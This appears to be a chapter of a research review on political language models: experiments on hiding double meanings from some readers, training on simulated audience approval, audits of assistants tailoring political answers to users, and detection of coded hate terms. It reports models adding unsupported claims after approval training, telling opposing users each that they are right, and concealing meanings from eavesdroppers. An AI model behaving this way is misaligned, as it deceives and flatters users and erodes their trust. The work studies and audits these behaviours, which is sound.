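This resembles multiplying a dog whistle's sensitivity by its specificity. The table gives percentages averaged over all messages, so the last column cannot be calculated exactly from the other two.

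| Who or what wrote the messages | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| A fixed rule: give a synonym for the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |

Gemma's hints helped the informed reader as much as people's hints did, but revealed far more to the uninformed reader. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lower than a rule that ignores the secret word.

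Language models acted as both the informed and the uninformed readers. In a check on 117 items, they agreed with the most popular human answer 88.9 per cent of the time as informed readers, but only 66.7 per cent of the time as uninformed ones. The leakage figures, where the models did worst, are therefore less certain than the utility figures.

*Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) came closer to political writing with a game about censorship. An author model writes up to ten stories about a banned topic, such as democracy. The model succeeds when a sympathetic critic recognises the topic but an inquisitor mistakes the story for praise of something the state approves of. Gemini 2.5 Pro plays both readers. The critic can consult everything the author has written, while the inquisitor has only a profile of the author and a record of its own past verdicts.

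GPT-5 averaged 2.2 successes out of a possible 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.85. A control author with no banned message to hide scored 0.4, because the critic sometimes found dissent in innocent stories. Some of GPT-5's successes may also be false positives. They all came after it had switched from stories to texts such as neutral manuals, which the critic read as parodies of the state. GPT-5 never succeeded when the profile described the author as disloyal.

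The same researchers also had models give clues to pictures, with the aim that some but not all of the other players would guess correctly. GPT-5's clues were so literal that everyone guessed correctly 75 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave two of the four players the same set of stories. When they specified in the prompt who else had the stories, the stronger models gave 30 to 50 per cent fewer obvious clues.

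When the prompt didn't mention that another player had the stories, GPT-5 mostly stopped referring to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro still referred to them in 83 per cent of its clues and scored at least as well as when it was told, although its written reasoning showed awareness of the other player's knowledge only about 5 per cent of the time. The stories in its prompt had shaped its clues in a way that could help the player who had also read them. A model that has learned from one community's writing could likewise send that community signals without being asked or planning to.

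Older studies suggest why models reveal too much. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) used a game in which one player gives a partner hints about secret keywords while an eavesdropper listens. They asked models to predict the eavesdropper's guess. Most predicted that she would break the code on nearly every turn, including the first, when she could only guess at random. She succeeded about half the time. The models answered as if she could see the keywords, and they gave the hints even though they expected her to break the code.

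Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had GPT-5 play a game in which three insiders must expose an outsider without letting him work out their secret word. The insiders won none of their games, though they would have won about 23 per cent by ignoring the secret word and always accusing whoever spoke first. Telling models to be more secretive made little difference. But the researchers also found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracked how secretive its instructions were. When they strengthened that pattern, the outsider guessed the word much less often. A model that fails to hide a meaning when asked may therefore still be able to do so.

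These games may underestimate what models can do with political language. Players have to invent a code on the spot, but a speechwriter can borrow one that a community already uses, and models are trained on a great deal of what communities write. Newer models may also do better. Ahuja and colleagues note that several were released after their experiments, and that larger reasoning models tended to beat smaller ones.

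No one seems to have run the hymn experiment with a model as the speechwriter. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a model for a persuasive message with a second meaning and tested it on human insiders and outsiders. Avsian and Heck included human readers, but those readers were solving a word puzzle and knew there was a secret to find. Someone listening to a speech usually has no such warning, so a hint that fails in the puzzle might go unnoticed in a speech. A study would need to measure the sensitivity and specificity of the model's message and compare them with those of a human-written message with the same purpose.

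### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of training models to win over an audience. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: writing campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, sales pitches from product descriptions, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

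For each source, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people each chose the one they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about both versions.

GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people, each from a short character description. Some characters came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

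The table shows the results of training with text feedback. An untrained model would win 50 per cent of contests against itself. For speeches and posts, "deceptive" means that the text contained a number or other quantitative claim that was not in the source. For sales pitches, it means that the pitch used an unfair or misleading sales practice.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model (%) | Deceptive messages before training (%) | Deceptive messages after training (%) |
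|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches, Llama | 54.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Speeches, Qwen | 53.0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Sales pitches, Qwen | 50.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Posts, Llama | 52.4 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Posts, Qwen | 57.5 | 1.7 | 4.8 |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. Populist language in the speeches, such as "take back" or "the system is broken", also rose, from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent for Llama and from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent for Qwen. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off in elections look clearer than it was by combining results from the two models. The 4.9 per cent gain in votes is Llama's, but the 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation and the 12.5 per cent increase in populist rhetoric are Qwen's. Qwen's votes rose by only 2.4 points under the training method that produced those increases.

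El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism increased again, by an average of 19 per cent of its starting rate, and misleading sales pitches increased by 18 per cent of theirs. Disinformation in the speeches did not change on average, so the earlier result for disinformation may depend on how the researchers describe the audience.

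They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches from Llama. The trained model's version won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 per cent, close to its win rate with simulated shoppers. The statistical test treated the choices as independent, although only 38 people made them, so the result is somewhat less certain than reported. No human voters judged the speeches.

The study measured deception and populist rhetoric, not double meaning, but training on approval could in principle reward dog whistles too. In the persona model's worked example, a coded phrase won more total support from a mixed audience than either silence or plain speech. Training that keeps whatever such an audience prefers could therefore select coded phrases, even if the developers had never thought of them.

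This experiment was unlikely to reveal that effect. A single model played every voter, so the audience had no separate in-group and out-group. The model still has what it learned about politics when it is asked to speak as Dorothy.

The paper prints only one set of speeches side by side, and in that set training made the language more explicit. The untrained model called the candidate a "defender of our Constitution" without saying who was attacking it. After training, the speech named "the radical progressive left". One example cannot show a trend, but human readers from different political communities could look for one by comparing many speeches from before and after training.

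## Whether an assistant gives different users different political answers

El and Zou trained their models to write speeches that a whole simulated audience would prefer. An assistant that talks to users privately can instead agree with a conservative in one conversation and a liberal in the next, and neither user sees the other's answer. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user *sycophancy*. Post-training can encourage it when it rewards answers that people rate highly, since people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

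Knowing details about a reader seems to make an argument only slightly more persuasive, but giving opposite answers to users who disagree could still reinforce what they already think. An evaluator who can write the prompts can look for such answers with a *matched-prompt audit*, in which she asks a model the same question many times and varies only the information about the user.

### How the audit works

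To test whether an assistant tailors its political answers to the user, an evaluator can ask a question in the same words each time and change only what the prompt reveals about the user. A version of the prompt can state the user's political identity outright or imply it through the user's opinions. One version should reveal nothing about the user, to show the model's default answer. Social scientists have long used this design to detect discrimination, for example by sending employers job applications that differ only in whether the name suggests a black or a white applicant.

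Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The evaluator therefore runs each version many times, each in a fresh conversation. She or an LLM judge then records whether each answer takes a position and, if so, where that position falls on a scale.

She then compares the difference between users with the variation between repeated runs. Suppose that 50 conversations with a liberal user average 6.5 on a ten-point scale, and 50 with a conservative user average 5.3. Scores for the same user have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is

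√(1.5²/50 + 1.5²/50) = 0.3

The 1.2-point gap is four times its standard error, so chance would very rarely produce it. With only two conversations per user, the standard error would be 1.5 points, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance.

It also helps to include a question on which agreeing with the user is harmless. If the model doesn't adapt its answer to that question, it may have missed the cue about the user, and the fact that it doesn't adapt its political answers would prove little.

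### Six assistants and five topics

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, preregistered the scripts and scoring, then ran 7,500 conversations with six systems. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. Each scripted user revealed an opinion during a seven-turn chat without naming a party. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, without hinting at which answer would be welcome. Each combination of system, topic and user had 50 conversations.

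Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers. On the abortion scale, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The table compares the two most opposed users. The averages leave out refusals.

| System | Answers taking a position, strong conservative (%) | Answers taking a position, strong liberal (%) | Average position, strong conservative | Average position, strong liberal |
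|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 90 | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 26 | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 14 | 24 | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9 | 31 | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35 | 5 | mixed | too few answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | none | none |

On abortion, GPT-5.5 answered nearly everyone and shifted its position towards the user's, giving liberals a strongly pro-choice answer and conservatives a compromise. DeepSeek usually refused, but when it answered, it told strong conservatives that abortion should be illegal and strong liberals that it should be legal in nearly all cases. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals an answer near the middle.

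Averages like these can mislead when a system answers one group more often than the other, because the extra answers may be unusual. Timoneda checked for this by dropping the extra answers, first from the top of the better-answered group's scores and then from the bottom. DeepSeek's gap stayed at 7.8 points or more. Claude's could be anywhere from −0.4 to 4.6 points, so it may not have a gap at all, but it clearly answered strong conservatives far more often than anyone else.

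A system that refused to answer the final question could still have expressed views earlier in the conversation. In an exploratory analysis, the judges also scored replies to the opinions that users had volunteered before that question. For the last of these opinions, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Claude's replies to strong conservatives averaged 2.97, but all of them disagreed with the user, who wanted no exceptions, by arguing for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. The score doesn't reflect this disagreement because the scale counts "illegal with exceptions" as a restrictive position even when it contradicts the user.

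After users had talked about their views, DeepSeek took a position on Catalan independence in at least 65 per cent of its answers to every group, including undecided users. On a scale where 10 is unambiguous support for independence, its answers averaged 1.74 for strong unionists and 9.81 for strong supporters of independence. Grok leaned unionist whoever asked, but it took a position in 56 per cent of its answers to strong unionists and only 5 per cent of those to strong supporters of independence.

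The systems' answers varied much less on settled questions. All six condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers almost identical answers. Grok was the exception, averaging 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.78 with strong sceptics. It sided outright with one group of sceptics in 22 per cent of its answers and with the other in 31 per cent, calling the warming mostly natural.

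Timoneda counts Gemma among the five systems that held firm on these topics, but this overstates Gemma's consistency. When Gemma took a position, it followed the science, but it took one in only 52 to 58 per cent of its answers to climate sceptics, compared with at least 96 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

Every system adapted to the user's taste in pizza. The systems that gave no opinion on abortion were therefore able to agree with a user, but something in their training or instructions prevented this on politics.

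The scores depend on the judges, and a human checked their work only on abortion answers from an earlier GPT release. None of those answers argued for restricting abortion, so the check did not cover the part of the scale where DeepSeek's and Grok's answers to conservatives fell. The judges also read each answer without the conversation around it. When a system was asked whether Nazism was evil and replied "Yes", one judge often scored the answer 5 and the other 0, which made Gemma and Grok seem to soften under pressure. This apparent softening disappeared once the scoring took account of the question.

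### Loaded words, loaded premises and stated ideology

A user can also reveal her politics through how she words a question. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, compared this kind of cue with an explicit statement of ideology. Their test, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They ran it on ten models, seven with downloadable weights and three commercial. The gaps in the table are differences in the model's position on a five-point scale.

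| What varied | Example of two opposed versions | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | "Russia's unprovoked invasion" or "Russia's special military operation" | 0.74 |
| Premise | Asking how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive, or how immigration depresses wages | 1.14 |
| Stated ideology | "I am … liberal" or "I am … conservative", before the same survey question | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

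The user's stated ideology mattered far more than race, gender, age or education, which had small and inconsistent effects.

The average gap is largest for premises, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the two versions are about different things. A model can explain both how immigrants pay taxes and how they compete for jobs without contradicting itself. In multiple-choice tests, models with downloadable weights agreed with both sides' statements in about a fifth of topic-and-country combinations on average.

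The test of terms is better controlled because both versions ask about the same policy, such as whether Britain should give Ukraine military assistance. Changing the terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the downloadable models and 4.2 per cent for the commercial ones. Reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers (24.0 per cent for the downloadable models) than in free text (9.8 per cent). Random variation would produce reversals in both directions, but in free text no more than 1 per cent of pairs moved away from the side the wording favoured. The terms still carry claims of their own, since "unprovoked" implies something about who started the war.

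An evaluator has to repeat each prompt because a model's answers can vary even when the prompt is identical. In the multiple-choice test of terms, Command A gave almost exactly the same answer each time a prompt was repeated, and changing the terms moved its answer by 1.19 points, so a single pair of answers would have been informative. Changing the terms moved Qwen 3.6's answer by only 0.51 points on average, while the highest and lowest of its five answers to an identical prompt were typically 1.7 points apart, so a single pair would have revealed almost nothing about the effect of the terms.

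Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that some models refused questions from conservatives more often than questions from liberals. On the first attempt, Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5 per cent of questions from users described as conservative and 3.1 per cent from those described as liberal. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 25.5 and 16.2 per cent, respectively. Timoneda found the opposite pattern for Claude Opus 4.8 on abortion, so a developer's name is a poor guide to which users its models will answer.

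### Who the model takes the tester to be

Researchers have often reported that language models lean left, usually after giving them a political questionnaire with no information about who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether that information changes the answers. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the questions came from Pew surveys, so the researchers knew how Democrats and Republicans had answered them.

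On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers on 70 to 77 per cent of questions, depending on the model. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent. The conservative sentence changed the answers about five times as much as rerunning the same prompt did.

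Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of the shift probably occurs because the model responds to "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. But they also introduced the user as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which does not sound like a request to play a part. The answers again moved to the right, but by less. Introducing the user as a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress made little difference. Two evaluators who introduce themselves honestly could therefore get different results from the same model.

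The paper's title makes the stronger claim that the usual leftward lean is partly an attempt to please whoever the model thinks is testing it. When the researchers asked models to describe the person behind an unmarked question, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. In 75 per cent of cases, models also said that this person wanted the answer Democrats prefer, compared with 87 per cent for a declared progressive and 19 per cent for a declared conservative.

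This evidence is suggestive but open to doubt. The models placed the imagined researcher's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. If their answers were tailored to a left-wing academic, telling them that a retiree had received the survey in the mail should have changed those answers noticeably. On the 30 most partisan questions, this moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the conservative sentence did. A model may also predict that the person asking wants to hear a particular answer simply because it rates that answer as correct. The experiment clearly shows that a stated identity changes the result, but it doesn't show how much of the default lean comes from a guess about the tester.

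### What a neutral test misses

In Timoneda's tests, DeepSeek told users on both sides of the Catalan independence question that they were right. Testing only with users who revealed nothing about themselves would have missed this and made DeepSeek look cautious. It refused to take a position every time such a user first asked the question. When pressed, it sometimes gave an answer, and those answers leaned mildly towards Spanish unity.

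Averaging results across several kinds of user can hide the problem too. A model that scores 1 with conservatives and 9 with liberals averages 5, the same as a model that gives everyone a balanced answer. A model that refuses everyone also averages 5 if the evaluator scores refusals as neutral. With refusals scored this way, the average on abortion changed only from 5.10 for Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3 in July, even though the score for answers that took a position with strong liberals fell from 9.24 to 4.41. The results of auditing one release may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

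Developers' published tests mostly vary the question rather than the user. According to Timoneda, OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts with five different political slants, and Anthropic uses paired prompts that ask its models for opposing positions. POLI-SHIFT shows that slanted wording can reveal something about the user, so these tests may catch some adaptation. They are less likely to catch an assistant that changes its answer after several turns of conversation, because each prompt stands alone.

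An evaluator can make a test more like ordinary use by letting the user's opinions emerge in conversation and asking for answers in free text. She should also press the model for an answer if it doesn't take a position at first. DeepSeek took a position on Catalonia in 19 per cent of its first answers to users who had revealed an opinion, but in over 90 per cent after one request to be direct.

### When a difference counts as segmentation

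A shift in a score alone does not show that an assistant is sending different groups different messages in a troubling way. An assistant can say "undocumented" to one user and "illegal" to another, or start with a policy's costs for one and its benefits for the other, and still give both the same information. Before calling the difference segmentation, an evaluator should find claims that cannot both be true, or important facts that only one group receives.

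Suppose a city is voting on whether to limit rent increases to 3 per cent a year, and a conservative user and a liberal user each ask an assistant what the measure would do. The assistant tells the conservative that this "price control" would cover both new and old buildings, and that the city's own study forecasts 4 per cent fewer flats for rent within ten years. It tells the liberal that this "tenant protection" would save the average tenant $60 a month and exempt new buildings.

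The two labels differ in vocabulary. The statements about new buildings contradict each other, so at least one user received a false claim. The forecast and the saving could both be true, but each user received only one. These differences may have occurred by chance in a single run, so the evaluator repeats each conversation 50 times and counts how many answers contain each statement.

| Statement | Answers to the conservative (of 50) | Answers to the liberal (of 50) |
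|---|---|---|
| The limit covers new buildings | 44 | 3 |
| The limit exempts new buildings | 2 | 45 |
| The city expects fewer flats for rent | 47 | 4 |
| The average tenant would save $60 a month | 38 | 46 |

The assistant's contradictory answers about new buildings vary with the user's politics. If both users had read "covers" about half the time, the assistant would merely be unreliable on this point. It mentions the saving to most users on both sides, so the omission from the first conservative answer was mostly chance. It rarely mentions the forecast to the liberal. Before concluding that the assistant withholds the forecast, the evaluator should have the liberal ask whether the measure has any drawbacks. If the assistant then mentions it, it had given the forecast less emphasis. If it still doesn't, the liberal will vote without information that the conservative has.

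Comparing recommendations takes more care than comparing facts. An assistant might tell one user "vote yes if lower rents matter most to you" and another "vote no if owners' freedom matters most to you." These answers are compatible, and the assistant could honestly give both to everyone. But it contradicts itself if it tells one user, as its own view, that the city should adopt a measure and tells another that the city should reject it.

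By this standard, DeepSeek's answers on Catalonia are segmented, because the scoring counted only positions that the system presented as its own or as correct. Grok's answers on climate change are a clearer case, because the cause of global warming is a matter of fact and Grok gave some sceptics a different cause than it gave other users. Most of the gaps in POLI-SHIFT are harder to classify. A shift from "strongly agree" to "agree" may be only a change of emphasis, but a model that supports military aid under one wording and opposes it under another has contradicted itself.

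None of the three studies recorded which facts each user received. Gemma's refusals may have left climate sceptics without information that other users got, but a model can describe the evidence while refusing to take a position, and Gemma may have described it earlier in the conversation. Timoneda plans to publish every transcript, so other researchers will be able to count the facts on each side.

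## Recognising coded terms with dictionaries and language models

A matched-prompt audit compares the answers that different users receive, so it would miss a coded phrase that an assistant gives to everyone. To catch such a phrase, an evaluator has to find the code within a single text. The simplest way is to search for terms from an existing list. Deciding whether a listed term has its coded meaning in a particular sentence is harder, and finding codes that nobody has listed is hardest.

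### Searching for listed terms

In 2023, Mendelsohn and colleagues published a glossary of 340 English terms, mostly American, with more than 1,000 variants. Each entry gives the term's coded meaning, the persona it signals and a real example. The researchers found the terms in academic papers, news reports, blogs and wikis, so the glossary consists mainly of codes that outsiders had already exposed. The researchers were themselves outsiders to nearly all of the communities that use the terms, and they point out that insiders have little reason to help with such a list.

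They used the glossary to count speeches containing racial terms in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020. The share of such speeches rose from the civil rights era until the 1990s, which matches historians' accounts. But the count includes every use of a term, innocent or not. For example, the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were extremely conservative. Soon afterwards, the speakers who mentioned him were more liberal on average, probably because critics of the advertisement about him had started to cite it. A search for his name finds these critics as well as the conservatives.

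Researchers describe a detector's mistakes with two figures. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 speeches contain a racial code, and that a program flags 60 speeches, 30 of them correctly. *Precision* is the share of flagged speeches that really contain a code, here 30/60, or 50 per cent. *Recall* is the share of coded speeches that the program flags, here 30/50, or 60 per cent. The *F-score*, or F1, combines the two:

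F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is about 55 per cent. A program that flagged all 1,000 speeches would have perfect recall but only 5 per cent precision, and its F1 would be below 10 per cent.

Automated filters for offensive language miss many coded terms. Mendelsohn and her colleagues took 237 hateful sentences with a blank where the target group belonged. They filled the blank with the group's ordinary name, a slur or a coded term, and scored the results with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The sentences with coded terms scored lower than either of the other kinds, though the rest of each sentence was the same. Slurs scored lower on average than ordinary group names, so the tool may not have recognised some of the slurs either. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Large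 Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* that Google is shutting the tool down, and they still describe research on recognising coded antisemitism automatically as "nascent".

A language model might do better than a filter because it was trained on explanations of many codes. In 2023 the researchers tested how many of the glossary's coded meanings GPT-3 could give. When the prompt contained no definition of "dog whistle" and no hint of a secret, GPT-3 gave the coded meaning in 8.5 per cent of its answers. When the prompt contained both, with the hint worded as a question about what a term "secretly" means to a certain kind of person, the figure rose to 54.3 per cent. An evaluator reading an unfamiliar text could give such a hint only if they already suspected the term.

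When prompted for examples of dog whistles, GPT-3 produced 69.4 per cent of the glossary's terms from formal politics but only 12.9 per cent of those from online communities. It may have learned the political terms from articles that exposed them. If so, models would miss the same terms that public lists miss.

### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

"Soy" usually refers to a bean, but on some forums it mocks liberal men as effeminate. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues collected examples of such coded uses for *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024). They started with about 7 million passages from Reddit and the Congressional record that contained a term from the glossary. They gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and ten passages containing it, and asked which ones used the term as a dog whistle. GPT-4's answers varied between attempts, so they asked three times in separate conversations and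 kept only the answers that stayed the same.

This procedure produced 16,550 coded examples from just over 100,000 passages, or about one in six. A plain search for the glossary's terms would have flagged every passage. The true share of coded uses may be higher, since requiring three matching answers raises precision but lowers recall. The researchers' final check covered only passages that GPT-4 had kept, so it could not find coded uses that GPT-4 had missed.

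In that check, they read 400 of the examples and found that 85.3 per cent used the term in the glossary's coded sense. Precision was about 96 per cent in an earlier trial, but it used only 124 passages and 13 terms. Some of the 400 examples used a term in a coded sense that the glossary did not list. For example, the glossary describes "terrorist" as a code for Muslims, but one Reddit user applied it to liberals who support gay and transgender rights. Counting such cases as correct raises the precision to 89.4 per cent.

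Most of the remaining errors involved people discussing a code rather than using it to attack anyone. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims abroad feared the United States would turn its "terrorist campaign into a war against Islam". She was warning against the association between Muslims and terrorism, but GPT-4 labelled her remark a dog whistle. An evaluator who used the same method on a model's output would probably also flag essays that explain or criticise coded language.

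The prompt in this task gave GPT-4 a good deal of help by naming the term and its coded meaning. In a harder test, Kruk and her colleagues gave models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, without saying which term to look for. The models had to say whether a dog whistle was present, identify it and define it. The researchers also recruited 62 online workers, who chose terms and definitions from a list of options. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the results shown, the models' prompts included a few worked examples.

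| Question | Online workers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog whistle present? | 66.8 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Which words are the dog whistle? | 49.0 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| What does it mean? | 47.3 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

Both models often flagged a sentence as suspect but picked out the wrong words or misinterpreted them. They still did much better than the workers. This comparison is a weak test, because dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by most readers and the workers were probably unfamiliar with most of these codes. The researchers did not test experts or members of the communities that use them.

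When Kruk and her colleagues asked models to tell coded uses of a term from ordinary ones, Gemini's interface blocked some answers about passages with words such as "groomers", even after they had turned down its safety settings. An evaluator should count such refusals separately, since treating them as "no code found" would make the most provocative texts seem to contain no coded terms.

### Finding codes that nobody has listed

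*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2025) introduces the FETCH! benchmark, which tests whether a program can extend a list of known dog whistles. Each program was given a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that appeared in it, and had to find the rest.

The data came from three collections. The first was about 16,000 Reddit posts and speeches from *Silent Signals*, all of which GPT-4 had classified as containing a dog whistle. The second was about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. The third was 7 million Twitter posts, 6 million of which contained none of the listed terms.

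Most of the earlier methods rely on *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences, learned from text so that items used in similar ways have similar numbers. Word2Vec gives each word a single embedding, and researchers used it to collect the words whose embeddings were closest to those of known codes. This works badly for a word with two meanings. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (2021) explains that sentences about frozen water outnumber those that use "ice" as a drug term, so the word's embedding mostly reflects its ordinary meaning.

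That 2021 paper introduced a method that uses context. It hides a known code in a sentence and has a language model predict words for the gap. It can predict only single words or pieces of words, so it cannot find a phrase such as "climate alarmists". A later version can find phrases, but it first shortlists them with Word2Vec. Sasse and her colleagues think this step discards the more complex phrases.

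<br>

Their own system, EarShot, compares whole posts. It computes an embedding for every post and, for each post that contains a known code, finds the post with the most similar embedding. Two posts can be close in meaning without sharing any words, so the second post may contain a different code. In the *direct* version, a language model then lists any dog whistles in the posts found this way. In the *filtered* version, a classifier first removes those that do not seem hateful or coded, and a keyword program picks out the most important terms from the rest.

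The researchers scored the results with F0.5, a variant of the F-score that gives precision more weight, because a person would have to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

In the earlier example, with 50 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall, F0.5 is about 52 per cent. The table shows the best result for each approach, in per cent.

| Posts | Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
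|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Signals* | Word2Vec | 5.50 | 8.40 | 5.91 |
| *Silent Signals* | EarShot, direct | 20.31 | 56.30 | 23.29 |
| *Silent Signals* | EarShot, filtered | 14.86 | 13.45 | 14.55 |
| Gab | Word2Vec | 1.64 | 4.12 | 1.86 |
| Gab | EarShot, direct | 2.97 | 13.58 | 3.52 |
| Gab | EarShot, filtered | 14.81 | 1.65 | 5.70 |
| Twitter | Word2Vec | 2.97 | 1.47 | 2.47 |
| Twitter | EarShot, direct | 0.94 | 60.29 | 1.17 |
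| Twitter | EarShot, filtered | 10.00 | 1.47 | 4.63 |

The paper reports that the earlier methods scored below 5 per cent everywhere, but Word2Vec reached 5.91 per cent on the *Silent Signals* posts. The methods that fill gaps in sentences did worse, scoring no higher than about 2 per cent.

EarShot did well only where every post contained a dog whistle. GPT-4 had chosen those posts, so the sample may over-represent codes that language models easily recognise. Neither the direct nor the filtered version would save a human reviewer much work. On Twitter, the direct version found 60 per cent of the missing terms, but more than 99 per cent of the terms it suggested were not on the list. The filtered version made far fewer wrong suggestions but found only about two of the roughly 140 missing terms.

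The precision figures are somewhat too low, because a real dog whistle missing from the glossary counted as an error. The recall figures may be too high, because every "undiscovered" term came from a published list that the language models may have seen in training. EarShot also used small models, the largest with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so a current frontier model might do considerably better.

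### Learning a community's vocabulary

An evaluator who suspects that coded terms come from a particular community can study how its members write. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. They used statistics on word use to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum. Sociologists who specialise in these groups then read ten posts for each word and judged whether it belonged to the group's language.

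The experts considered whether seeing the word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the group. This test is similar to the ratio in Henderson and McCready's persona model, which compares how often insiders and outsiders use a phrase. The experts judged 1,401 of the Incels candidates and 399 of the Stormfront candidates to be in-group language.

The researchers asked seven language models to make the same judgements. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, did best, with an F1 of 80.0 per cent on Incels and 64.4 per cent on Stormfront. Labelling every candidate an in-group word would have scored 63 per cent on Incels, where nearly half the candidates were in-group words, but only 23 per cent on Stormfront, where 13 per cent were. Llama therefore improved on that baseline by much more on Stormfront (about 41 points) than on Incels (17 points).

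Many Incels words are also easy to spot because members build them from a few parts, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Even a reader who has never seen "looksmaxx" can tell that it is jargon. When de Kock and colleagues removed words with the most common parts, the best F1 on Incels fell to 71.0 per cent. Dog whistles lack such telltale parts, so even this lower figure may overstate how well a model would recognise them.

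Adding example posts to the prompt generally raised recall but lowered precision when the models had to decide whether a word was in-group language. The researchers suspect that telling a model where the posts came from made it associate ordinary words with the group. The posts clearly helped Llama 3.3 define words that the experts had already confirmed. With only a general definition of in-group language in the prompt, 44.7 per cent of its definitions of Incels words were correct, and with ten posts this rose to 90.3 per cent. For Stormfront words, 73.5 per cent of its definitions were correct with ten posts.

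An evaluator should therefore probably separate the two steps, first deciding which words to investigate and then using the community's posts to work out what they mean. The posts don't always make the meaning clear. Stormfront members sign off with KLASP, which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle", but Llama 3.3 guessed "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". The forums also use "apache" for a joke that mocks transgender people, but all ten example posts were about real helicopters.

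A language model that misreads a coded term can miss a serious meaning. One post on the Incels forum described a film as being about "normies roping and mentalcels going ER". "Roping" means suicide, and "going ER" means committing mass murder like Elliot Rodger, whom the forum's members admire. Llama 3.3 translated "roping" as forming romantic relationships.

### Teaching newer models how codes work

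An evaluator can give a model a list of the ways people make codes, rather than a list of the codes themselves. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) sorts these ways into 11 classes and 33 narrower types. One class covers formal ciphers, such as "161" for AFA (Anti-Fascist Action), in which each digit is a letter's position in the alphabet. Others cover respelling, emoji, nicknames, metaphors and ordinary words with new meanings. Many of these codes are not dog whistles, because their users want to get past a platform's filters rather than hide their meaning from other readers.

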